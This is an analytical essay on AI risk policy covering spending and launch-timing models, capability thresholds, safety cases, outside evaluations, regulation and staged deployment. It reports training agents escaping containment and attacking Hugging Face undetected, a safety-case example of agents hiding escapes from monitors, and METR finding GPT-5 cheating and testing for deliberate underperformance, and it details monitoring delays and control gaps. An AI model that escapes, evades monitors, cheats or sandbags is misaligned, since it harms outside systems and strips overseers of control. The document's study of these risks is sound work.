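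How much to spend also depends on how far spending reduces the risk. Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years and that spending could remove at most half of it. Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This result counts only people alive today. If they also care about one future generation of the same size, the figure rises to 29.5%.

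Jones then tried 10 million random combinations of assumptions, with the initial risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of cases. But in a third of cases it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending reduced it too little. In the main example, spending would stop being worthwhile if it were five times less effective. Nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of safety research removes, so the study is stronger evidence for spending more on safety than for spending any particular amount.

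### When to launch

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks when it would be best for people alive today to launch AI far more capable than humans. Bostrom, a philosopher, compares the decision to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day without such AI. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without it. A successful launch would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − risk of annihilation) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%.

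The 97% limit assumes that a year of life many centuries from now is worth as much as next year. At the 3% discount rate that Bostrom uses in later versions, the 1,400 years are worth 1 / (0.03 + 1/1,400), or about 33 years, and the 40 years are worth 1 / (0.03 + 1/40), or about 18. The limit then falls to about 44%.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is mostly about how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. These are some of its best delays without discounting.

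| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is short when research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and often zero when research is very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it by 2 percentage points. But in the model, 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes in that year, and 80% of them would have survived a launch, so waiting also lowers survival by 2 points. These effects nearly cancel, and the best delay is only eight months.

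The 2.5% yearly death rate is too high for the near future. It comes from turning 40 years of remaining life into a constant yearly chance of death, although most people die old. At 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year. Using that rate in the same formula gives a best delay of about 11 years instead of eight months. A fuller calculation would give a somewhat shorter delay, because today's population would age and its death rate would rise.

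Bostrom's more detailed versions assume that safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished AI. In the main schedule, this research removes about 30% of the risk in the first 3.6 months and a quarter of the remainder over the next year, after which progress slows. If such AI is five years away and the risk today is 20%, the best pause before launch is about nine months. Bostrom therefore often favours developing the AI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. The case for a short pause depends on these assumed rates of safety progress.

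People who are old or ill gain most from an early launch, while young and healthy people have more time to wait. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom leaves future generations out of his analysis and says that it does not by itself imply particular policies.

### What a year's delay has to achieve

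A simpler calculation shows more clearly which assumptions matter. Suppose delaying AI by a year costs each person $2,700 in lost income, about 3% of US GDP per capita. At $10 million per statistical life, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts each person's risk of death by more than 2,700 / 10,000,000, which is 0.027 percentage points, or about 1 in 3,700.

If earlier AI would also halve a yearly death rate of 0.9%, a year's delay would add 0.45 percentage points to each person's risk of dying. The break-even point then rises almost 18-fold, to about 0.48 percentage points. If a life is valued at $10 million, the total cost of the delay is $47,700 per person.

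| Assumption | Cost of a year's delay per person | Loss per person in a catastrophe | Break-even cut in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay costs only income | $2,700 | $10 million | 0.027 |
| 10% chance that earlier AI halves the death rate | $7,200 | $10 million | 0.072 |
| Earlier AI certainly halves the death rate | $47,700 | $10 million | 0.48 |
| Only income, counting one future generation | $2,700 | $30 million | 0.009 |
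| Halved death rate, counting one future generation | $47,700 | $30 million | 0.16 |
| Halved death rate, with later effects discounted | $27,600 | $7.4 million | 0.37 |

The rows with a future generation follow Jones in valuing a future person's whole life at twice the value of an average American's remaining life today. The loss per person from extinction is then three times as large, and the break-even point falls by two-thirds. This adjustment applies only to extinction, because survivors of a smaller catastrophe could still have descendants.

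Discounting can raise or lower the break-even point, depending on whether the benefits come before or after the catastrophe. The last row assumes a 3% discount rate, a catastrophe after 10 years and medical benefits after 20. Because the benefits come later, they lose more of their value and the break-even point falls. If only income is at stake, the same discount rate raises the break-even point from 0.027 to 0.036 points, because the income is lost now and the catastrophe comes later.

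The number of years of life lost per death also matters. Most people who die in a given year are old, whereas a catastrophe would kill people of every age. If an ordinary death takes away 10 years of life and a death in a catastrophe takes away 40, the 0.45 points count for only about 0.11, and the break-even point falls to 0.14. This adjustment is wrong if the AI would also make old people young again, as Bostrom assumes.

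The calculation should also include doubt about what a delay achieves. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an extra year of safety work cuts the risk by one point, and an 80% chance that it does nothing. The expected cut is 0.2 points. That justifies the delay if the chance that earlier AI would halve the death rate is below 38%, since 0.027 + 0.38 × 0.45 is about 0.2. If there is also a 10% chance that the delay raises the risk by one point, for example because a less careful rival takes the lead, the expected cut falls to 0.1 points. The delay is then justified only if the chance of halving the death rate is below 16%.

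The size of the original risk is the most disputed input. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If a year's safety work removed a tenth of a 5% risk, the risk would fall by 0.5 percentage points, just above the break-even point with a halved death rate. If the risk were 1%, it would fall by 0.1 points, enough to outweigh lost income but not the loss of a halved death rate. A delay by a single developer would probably achieve less, because others would continue.

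### The burden of proof

Anyone who demands proof before acting is implicitly setting a threshold for how probable the harm must be. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a harm worth *H*, it is worth taking when the probability of that harm is above *C*/*H*. For example, a precaution that costs 1 and prevents a harm of 100 is worth taking at any probability above 1%. Refusing to act until the harm is more likely than not makes sense only if the harm is no more than twice the cost of preventing it. Demanding near-certain safety makes sense only if the possible harm is vastly larger than the benefit given up.

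The evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe is harder than this formula suggests, because mistakes in either direction can last. An ineffective rule can be hard to repeal, and some harms are permanent. Their report deliberately recommends no policy, so it leaves open how much evidence is enough.

Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, that policy should be informed by evidence and should also help produce it faster. They favour measures such as testing before release, monitoring for harm after it, and more disclosure by companies. Under this approach, a lack of evidence can be a reason for a rule, as long as the rule helps to produce the missing evidence.

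Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They too recommend starting with rules that help people identify and study risks. The two papers therefore differ more in the dangers they warn about than in the first steps they recommend.

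The case for such rules is stronger because AI companies control much of the relevant evidence, including what Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment and the safety test results Meta did not publish. If governments had to prove a danger before they could ask for such evidence, companies would have less reason to collect or share it. It makes sense to require developers to produce it. Whether they should also have to prove that a model is safe depends on how much harm it could do and how much would be lost by delaying its release.

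Qureshi (2024), in *Compounding Intelligence*, published by the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argues against early restriction and says developers should build and test models and learn from the results. Qureshi claims that trying to hold AI back would be futile because chips and openly available models would keep improving, and that a country that slowed down would be less prepared when its rivals had the same technology. Qureshi believes evaluations, monitoring and a more resilient society would be enough to handle the risks.

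There is some evidence that early rules can discourage useful work. Gans cites a study of medical implants, in which patenting fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law. Companies may therefore cut back before a restriction takes effect. The argument that restrictions are futile is weaker. If they made no difference to the pace of AI, they would not delay its benefits either. Qureshi's point about rivals is more serious, because a restriction could change who develops the most capable AI without making anyone safer. Learning from experience works well only when the harm is small enough to recover from.

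### Measures that work under most assumptions

If a measure is cheap enough, we can judge it worthwhile without a precise estimate of the risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, a measure that costs $10 per person is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by one in a million. A year's delay has to lower the risk by 270 times as much when only income is at stake. Several measures could plausibly achieve the one-in-a-million reduction, and they are useful even to people who disagree about growth, curvature or future generations.

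In one of Bostrom's simulations, the decision-maker doesn't know whether the initial risk is 1%, 99% or something in between, and gets test results as safety work proceeds. Testing raised the expected value of the outcome in all eight scenarios, by between 0.06% and 3.6%. It shortened the average delay from 6.3 years to 4.2 in one scenario and lengthened it from 1.3 years to 3.2 in another. A fixed pause can't adjust to test results. Tests help only if the decision-maker is willing to change plans in response, so they are less useful to a company that has already promised its customers a release date.

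Making decisions easier to reverse also helps. In the two-period example, the ability to withdraw a dangerous model raises the value of an early release from 4 to 10, and it has little downside if the model turns out to be safe. In Acemoglu and Lensman's theory, reversibility lowers the chance of getting trapped and so allows faster adoption. A hospital that keeps its old procedures working while it tries out AI gains the same kind of protection, though it has to pay for staff and systems that it may never need.

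Limiting only the most dangerous uses has a similar advantage over limiting all uses, because people can keep the benefits and learn from use elsewhere. Acemoglu and Lensman find that the ideal policy is a separate tax for each sector, based on the damage the technology could cause there. If that is impractical, a government can still do better than no regulation by barring the technology from the sectors with the greatest potential for harm until the risk is low enough. This approach works less well for a general-purpose model that is itself dangerous. For example, a ban on using the model in power grids would not stop it from attacking one.

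Jones's simulations suggest that spending on safety research and defences also does well across a wide range of assumptions. Defences such as faster software repairs and monitoring for new diseases are useful even if the threat comes from people without AI. The benefits of safety research are less certain, so a government could begin with a modest budget, measure which projects reduce failures in tests, and increase funding for those that do.

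## Thresholds, safety cases and outside checks

If a developer waits until a new model exists to decide how much risk to accept, it has to decide under pressure from customers, investors and rivals. The leading developers have therefore written down capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or regulator must take a stated action.

### How a commitment fixed in advance works

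For a threshold to work, the developer has to name the ability it is worried about, a test that can detect it, the result that counts as a trigger, and the action that follows. The threshold also needs a safety margin, so that the developer can finish the action before any model can do the harm that the ability makes possible. Without a test, a company can always say it has seen no proof of the ability, and if it hasn't named an action, it can announce that a model has crossed the threshold and carry on as before.

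OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, that its Astra model had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, which requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI had acted before it was sure that Astra met the threshold. On 7 August, 25 days before the date of *Path to Astra*, and after internal tests had shown significant progress, it announced that it had paused parts of the model's development, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

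Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. This threshold has the same parts, but they are harder to define precisely.

| Part | OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity | Anthropic's acceleration threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Attacking many well-protected systems through unknown flaws, without step-by-step guidance | AI progress at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because AI does the research |
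| Test | OpenAI's own evaluations | Trends in capability scores, early indicators and staff judgement |
| Trigger | OpenAI judges that a model meets the description | Anthropic observes or expects the doubling |
| Action | Stronger safeguards | Security projects, closer monitoring and published risk reports |
| Margin | OpenAI acted while the result was still uncertain | Expected progress counts as well as observed progress |

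Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, tests had to trigger an alarm while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the threshold, and the company repeated the tests at least every time effective compute grew fourfold. A model that narrowly avoided the alarm in one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next, leaving a safety margin of only a factor of 1.5. How long that margin lasts depends on the pace of progress. The first row below uses the growth rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, and the second row doubles the pace by squaring the yearly factor.

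| Growth in effective compute | Time to use up the sixfold margin | Time to the next test | Time left after that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold a year | 9.3 months | 7.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 100-fold a year | 4.7 months | 3.6 months | 1.1 months |

If capabilities improve twice as fast, a margin that used to give a developer two months to install safeguards gives it only one, even though the safeguards take as long to build as before.

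Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024 because it didn't think the science of testing could support a precise figure. It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to measure the margin (as recorded in its policy history). Informal estimates replaced the number. This was honest, but outsiders can no longer check whether the margin is large enough. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. At the faster pace in the table, effective compute would grow tenfold in six months, which exceeds the old sixfold margin. To cover such gaps, Anthropic promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed publicly.

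### Making the developer argue that a model is safe

With a threshold, a developer can continue until someone shows that a model has crossed it. A safety case reverses the burden of proof by requiring the developer to argue, with evidence, that a particular use is acceptably safe before going ahead. When evidence is thin, a safety case therefore stops work that a threshold would allow.

Aviation and nuclear power companies already use safety cases, arguments that start with a claim about one particular use, divide it into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. For example, a developer might claim that AI agents in training won't damage outside systems. It could argue that agents escape from their isolated environment in only one training run in 100, that its monitoring misses one escape in ten, and that staff stop nine in ten of the detected escapes in time. On these figures, harm follows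 19% of escapes (the 10% that monitoring misses, plus a tenth of the other 90%), or 0.19% of runs. Over 100 runs, the chance of at least one harmful escape is about 17%.

A good reviewer would ask whether these failures are independent. An agent clever enough to escape may also be clever enough to hide the escape from monitoring. If monitoring misses half of all escapes instead of a tenth, and the developer's figures for the environment and the emergency stop stay the same, the chance of harm over 100 runs rises to about 42%, which makes the safety case much weaker.

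OpenAI turned to safety cases after one of its research models gained limited internet access in September 2026. It published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, while its most capable models were still on hold. In it, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, daily operations and how to investigate incidents in which a model misbehaves. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability makes a model more complex in ways that are hard to predict.

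By 18 November OpenAI had made safety cases part of its procedures, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI relies on containment during research, on alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and on protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

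A figure like 35 seconds is useful because someone can test it. The attack on Hugging Face in July went on for several days, so a 35-second stop would have been quick enough, but OpenAI didn't know the attack was happening. The part of the argument that needs the most evidence is therefore whether the company would notice next time, because the case depends mostly on that.

Anthropic has moved in the same direction. When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, it stopped listing the controls that future models would need, which it had found "overly rigid", and recommended that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. It acknowledged that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Anthropic thinks third parties should decide which arguments are adequate, preferably under national regulation. Until they do, companies will usually approve their own safety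 cases.

A threshold can determine when a developer must make a safety case. Anthropic's policy for automated research works roughly this way, and in November the company declared that it had met the threshold.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", for which several conditions must all hold. Anthropic has to observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

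In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that pace means fitting two normal years of progress into one, or 81-fold growth. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Meeting the threshold therefore takes far more than doubling researchers' productivity.

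| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | A rewritten policy refers to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 2 April | Anthropic clarifies that it means overall capability, not researchers' productivity |
| 8 July | Anthropic revises the definition again |
| 14 August | Its risk report, which covers models up to 15 July, puts the speed-up below two |
| 26 October | Its share prospectus warns that it may notice an acceleration only afterwards |
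| 2 November | An amended prospectus admits that this has already happened, and warns that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review of the August report |
| 10 November | A second amendment declares the threshold met |

METR, which had read the private version of the August report, considered the risk from the July models low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward "not yet", according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). They also had to judge the cause of the speed-up. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the one in 2025, but it considered its models a key factor in keeping the faster trend going. Cotra, who took no part in METR's investigation and saw only the public evidence,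 concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic based its declaration of 10 November on the models it expected to build next and how fast its work was advancing as a whole, according to the filing, which Zinner quotes. It did not cite the behaviour of its current models. One day earlier, in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one covers only that model, while the declaration is about where the company's research is heading.

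The policy sensibly counts expectations, because by the time benchmark scores show that progress has doubled, the research behind them is already months old. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. As Zinner points out, Anthropic didn't disclose which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it redacted material from METR's assessment, including forecasts for future models.

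### What the declaration changed

Meeting the threshold obliged Anthropic to do surprisingly little that was new. Its policy lists several plans for this stage:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-equipped attackers
- central records of all critical AI development, which AI searches for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models
- systematic tests of Claude's tendencies, including study of the model's internal workings
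- an internal team that finds more ways around the safeguards than outside participants in its reward programme do
- risk reports on all of this, with outside review

Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, so part of the response came seven months before the trigger. After the declaration, the company said it was evaluating the implications and promised further reports. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. On 2 December, the July version of the policy was still current, according to the company.

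In the filing of 2 November, Anthropic said it had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. Yang (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, reported for the Chinese news site DoNews that the company was considering a change to its policy to preserve human control. At the end of November, Anthropic also postponed its next large training run, although the threshold did not require it to.

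The policy does contain firm promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. Neither condition is likely to hold often, since the leading US companies are usually only months apart. Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of the company's thresholds for automated research as not reached. But the forecasting company FutureSearch gives a roughly 31% chance that Google will report crossing one by the end of 2027, so Anthropic can hardly be certain that it has no close competitor.

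Anthropic justifies these conditions by arguing that if only careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances. The argument has some force, but a promise that depends on what rivals do gives the public much less assurance than the word "threshold" suggests.

### What a vague trigger leaves open

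Much of the disagreement about July came from the definition. The policy does not specify how sure Anthropic has to be of a doubling before it acts. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and treating that interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above two. Under the same policy, a company that acts only when a doubling is more likely than not would do nothing, while one that acts unless it can rule out a doubling with 90% confidence would have to act at once.

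The policy is also unclear about whether the threshold applies to a model or to the company. Some duties, including outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, begin when Anthropic concludes that a model is "highly capable" (that is, crosses the threshold). In November Anthropic met the threshold as a company but denied that its newest model did. The policy therefore leaves Anthropic to interpret whether the duty of outside review had begun.

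Anthropic can also change the definition. Since July, the threshold does not count as crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even when AI makes it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Suppose a company gains 10 points a year, the same as before, but would gain only 5 without AI. AI has doubled its pace, but the company has not met the threshold. Anthropic says the threshold should mark the start of self-reinforcing progress, and a steady trend is poor evidence of that. It concedes that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". The change probably did not affect the August verdict, because Anthropic's measured progress was speeding up, but it took effect only a week before the date that the report covers.

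Declaring a crossing late is a problem in itself. If Anthropic did cross the threshold by 15 July, it took 118 days to declare it. At twice the earlier pace, those 118 days would bring as much progress as nearly eight months did before.

Companies that assess themselves do not always play down their progress. Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of its own forecasts, when it could have waited for clearer measurements. It was also selling shares at the time, and fast progress attracts investors. The plainest statements about the threshold appeared in its prospectus, perhaps because a company can face legal claims if it misleads investors there. Whatever the motive, a better trigger would depend less on the company's own judgment. For example, Anthropic could promise to act as soon as an outside evaluator puts at least a 25% chance on a speed-up above a factor of two. By the rough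 calculation above, METR's estimate would have met that condition.

### Checks by outsiders

The simplest outside check is to read the company's own report. METR did this with another part of the August report, which covers the danger that models in important roles might pursue goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Such a review can find gaps in the reasoning but not results that the company left out. It can still improve the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February report, takes account of corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make after an earlier draft.

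In a time-limited test, outsiders examine the model itself, usually in the weeks before release. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes such a test of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR used AI to read the model's written reasoning, found many cases of cheating, and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR could not observe everything relevant, so it gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading. The answers raised METR's confidence, but they came from the developer itself. METR also warned that the method would need considerable work as models improved.

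METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic went deeper because it drew on internal records and interviews. But Brinsa notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try unreleased models.

Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In September, Amodei made them the first step of a plan for slower development, and Anthropic has since begun to work with them. Their main advantage is that they could raise a concern the week it arose, whereas METR's review of the August report appeared 113 days after the date the report covers. They can also follow up on something odd that nobody thought to put in a report.

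| Check | What outsiders can examine | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | The reasoning and data in a company's report | That the data are correct and complete |
| Time-limited test | How one version of a model behaves | How the company trained it and whether later versions are similar |
| Investigation of internal records | Trends, unreleased results and staff opinions | That the company has not held back important records |
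| Embedded evaluators | Much of the work as it happens | That access will continue after an unwelcome finding |

Closer access also creates dependence. People who sit with a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions, and an evaluator that loses its access is much less useful. Anthropic's policy says that an organisation carrying out the outside reviews it requires must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income and reputation. The people involved and their superiors must have no financial interest or close personal relationship either. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the company's directors, must approve them.

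An outside evaluator paid by the developer has a reason to keep the developer happy. METR avoided this by taking no payment for its assessment of Anthropic, but few organisations can lend a company a team for eleven weeks without charge. A public body could fund more checks from a levy on all developers, without letting a company choose who gets its money.

Control over publication matters as much as access. For the document review, Anthropic could veto the whole text or redact any part of it, and it did neither. For the deeper assessment, it could redact only non-public information, but it redacted heavily. This is understandable, because reviewers with more access have more confidential information to reveal. Better access for evaluators therefore doesn't automatically give the public more evidence. METR did secure the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its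 findings depended on them, so readers could at least tell that the public evidence was incomplete. Under the reviews that Anthropic's policy requires, reviewers must also assess whether the redactions are reasonable and whether they hide anything important to a disagreement.

None of these evaluators can stop a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They inform the board and the trust afterwards, and need their explicit approval only if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk. Staff are a further check, since at least 200 employees see the full risk report and can report violations anonymously. Outsiders can publish criticism, which a company that cares about its reputation will take seriously,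 but the company can still release the model.

### What current rules require

Governments have put some of these practices into law. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers of models whose training takes more than 10^26 operations, and places its main duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains their capability thresholds. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Before releasing a new or substantially changed frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and any role outside evaluators played. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

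Companies must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. The maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The law does not require anyone's approval for a release, and companies still set their own thresholds.

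The European Union's rules go further. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10^25 computing threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict or withdraw a model. But because the notice requirement depends on computing power, a large gain from better post-training may not trigger a new notice.

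The EU's voluntary Code of Practice fills part of that gap. Signatories agree to define risk levels with a safety margin and to send the Commission a report on each model before it goes on the market. They must update the report when new evidence undermines it. They must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Meta chose not to sign in 2025. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the law.

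In the United States, the main federal response is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from breaking into other systems.
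2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers and receives their reports.

The arrangement resembles the way banks check their own risks, and the outside auditor adds to what US law requires. But the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work, not whether they are strict enough, so a company with a weak threshold could pass the audit by applying it correctly. The accord also creates no new legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding" and left open the possibility of later laws.

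These rules are also poorly suited to the risk from automated AI research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* found that the early transparency laws do not focus on signs that AI is taking over AI research, so the public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. California's summaries of internal risks may help the state, but companies don't have to publish them.

Supporters of the accord disagree about whether it is enough. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei, who had signed it, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Two months later Amodei proposed legislation that would include testing, audits and embedded evaluators.

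## Ways to slow or stage deployment and what they buy

If outside checks show that a model needs stronger safeguards, the developer needs time to build them. Monitoring a released model more closely can gain a little time, and withholding the model or stopping training can gain more. The table lists the main measures from mildest to strongest.

| Measure | What it delays | What continues | Main cost | How outsiders could check |
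|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release with monitoring | Very little | Public use, internal use and research | Computing power for the monitors | Stage an incident and time the response |
| Staged release | Public use | Use by partners and inside the company | Lost sales and later benefits | See who can use the model |
| Wait before internal use | The new model's help with research | Research with older models | Slower research | Dated fingerprints of models, and usage records |
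| Limit on AI-driven research | Research above the limit | Sales and use of existing models | Slower research, possibly including safety work | Count chips and inspect what they run |
| Temporary pause | Training, and sometimes testing and internal use | Products already on sale | Idle chips and a smaller lead | Inspect records of training runs |

### Release with monitoring

OpenAI prepared to release Astra with stronger safeguards even though the model had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Monitoring delays a release only by the time it takes to set up, so its value depends on how quickly it detects problems.

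OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring system the company built for its own research. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the work. Even if OpenAI meets these targets, an attack could continue for an hour after the first sign of it. The monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, so a company with a fixed number of chips would have about 17% less computing power for the work itself (1 − 1/1.2).

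On 20 September, an agent in training got onto the public internet. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received the alert three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. In July, by contrast, agents had attacked Hugging Face for days without OpenAI's knowledge. Because the September alarm sounded only after the agent had got out, this kind of monitoring can cut short an attack that takes hours but can't take back a file that an agent has already posted online.

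### Staged release and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave selected defenders a head start through Project Glasswing. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes the project as an attempt to forestall a cybersecurity crisis.

The defenders' head start was short. Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same generation, came out about two months later, in June. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* accepts that Fable and Mythos were better at finding and exploiting security flaws, and calls the cautious roll-out justified, though it bases this on limited use of Fable. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download. It approached the performance of leading US models at lower cost, according to Quartz (2026). Similar overall performance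 doesn't prove that Kimi K3 could hack as well as Mythos Preview, but after July Anthropic could no longer count on deciding who had such abilities.

The head start was useful but too short for much of the repair work. If open-source maintainers worked at a steady pace from April to November, they finished only about 180 of their 629 fixes before Fable arrived. Large companies that repair their own software may have gained more. The surge in disclosures in June suggests that some of them were ready by then, but Microsoft's huge batch of fixes did not arrive until October.

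Staged release also did not restrict Anthropic's own research. Its researchers were already using Mythos Preview in March, before the public knew about it. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. A public release needs filters, user interfaces and legal work, while internal research use does not. The same delay leaves the public further behind when progress is faster. At the recent rate of 14 ECI points a year, a two-month delay puts the public about 2.3 points behind, and at twice that rate the gap is about 4.7 points.

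### A wait before internal use

A waiting period addresses the part that staged release leaves out. Amodei included one in the outline for US legislation that he published in November 2026. It has five elements:

- risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally
- mandatory tests by the government or by organisations it licenses
- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit on AI-driven research
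- pacing of the frontier as a whole

Under this outline, the government could block a company from training or using a model internally, as well as from releasing it publicly. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply.

The speed limit would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve later frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, a period an agency could extend substantially. Amodei calls it "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It applies to each model that advances the frontier but restricts only research aimed at making future models more capable, so staff can still use the new model for safety work.

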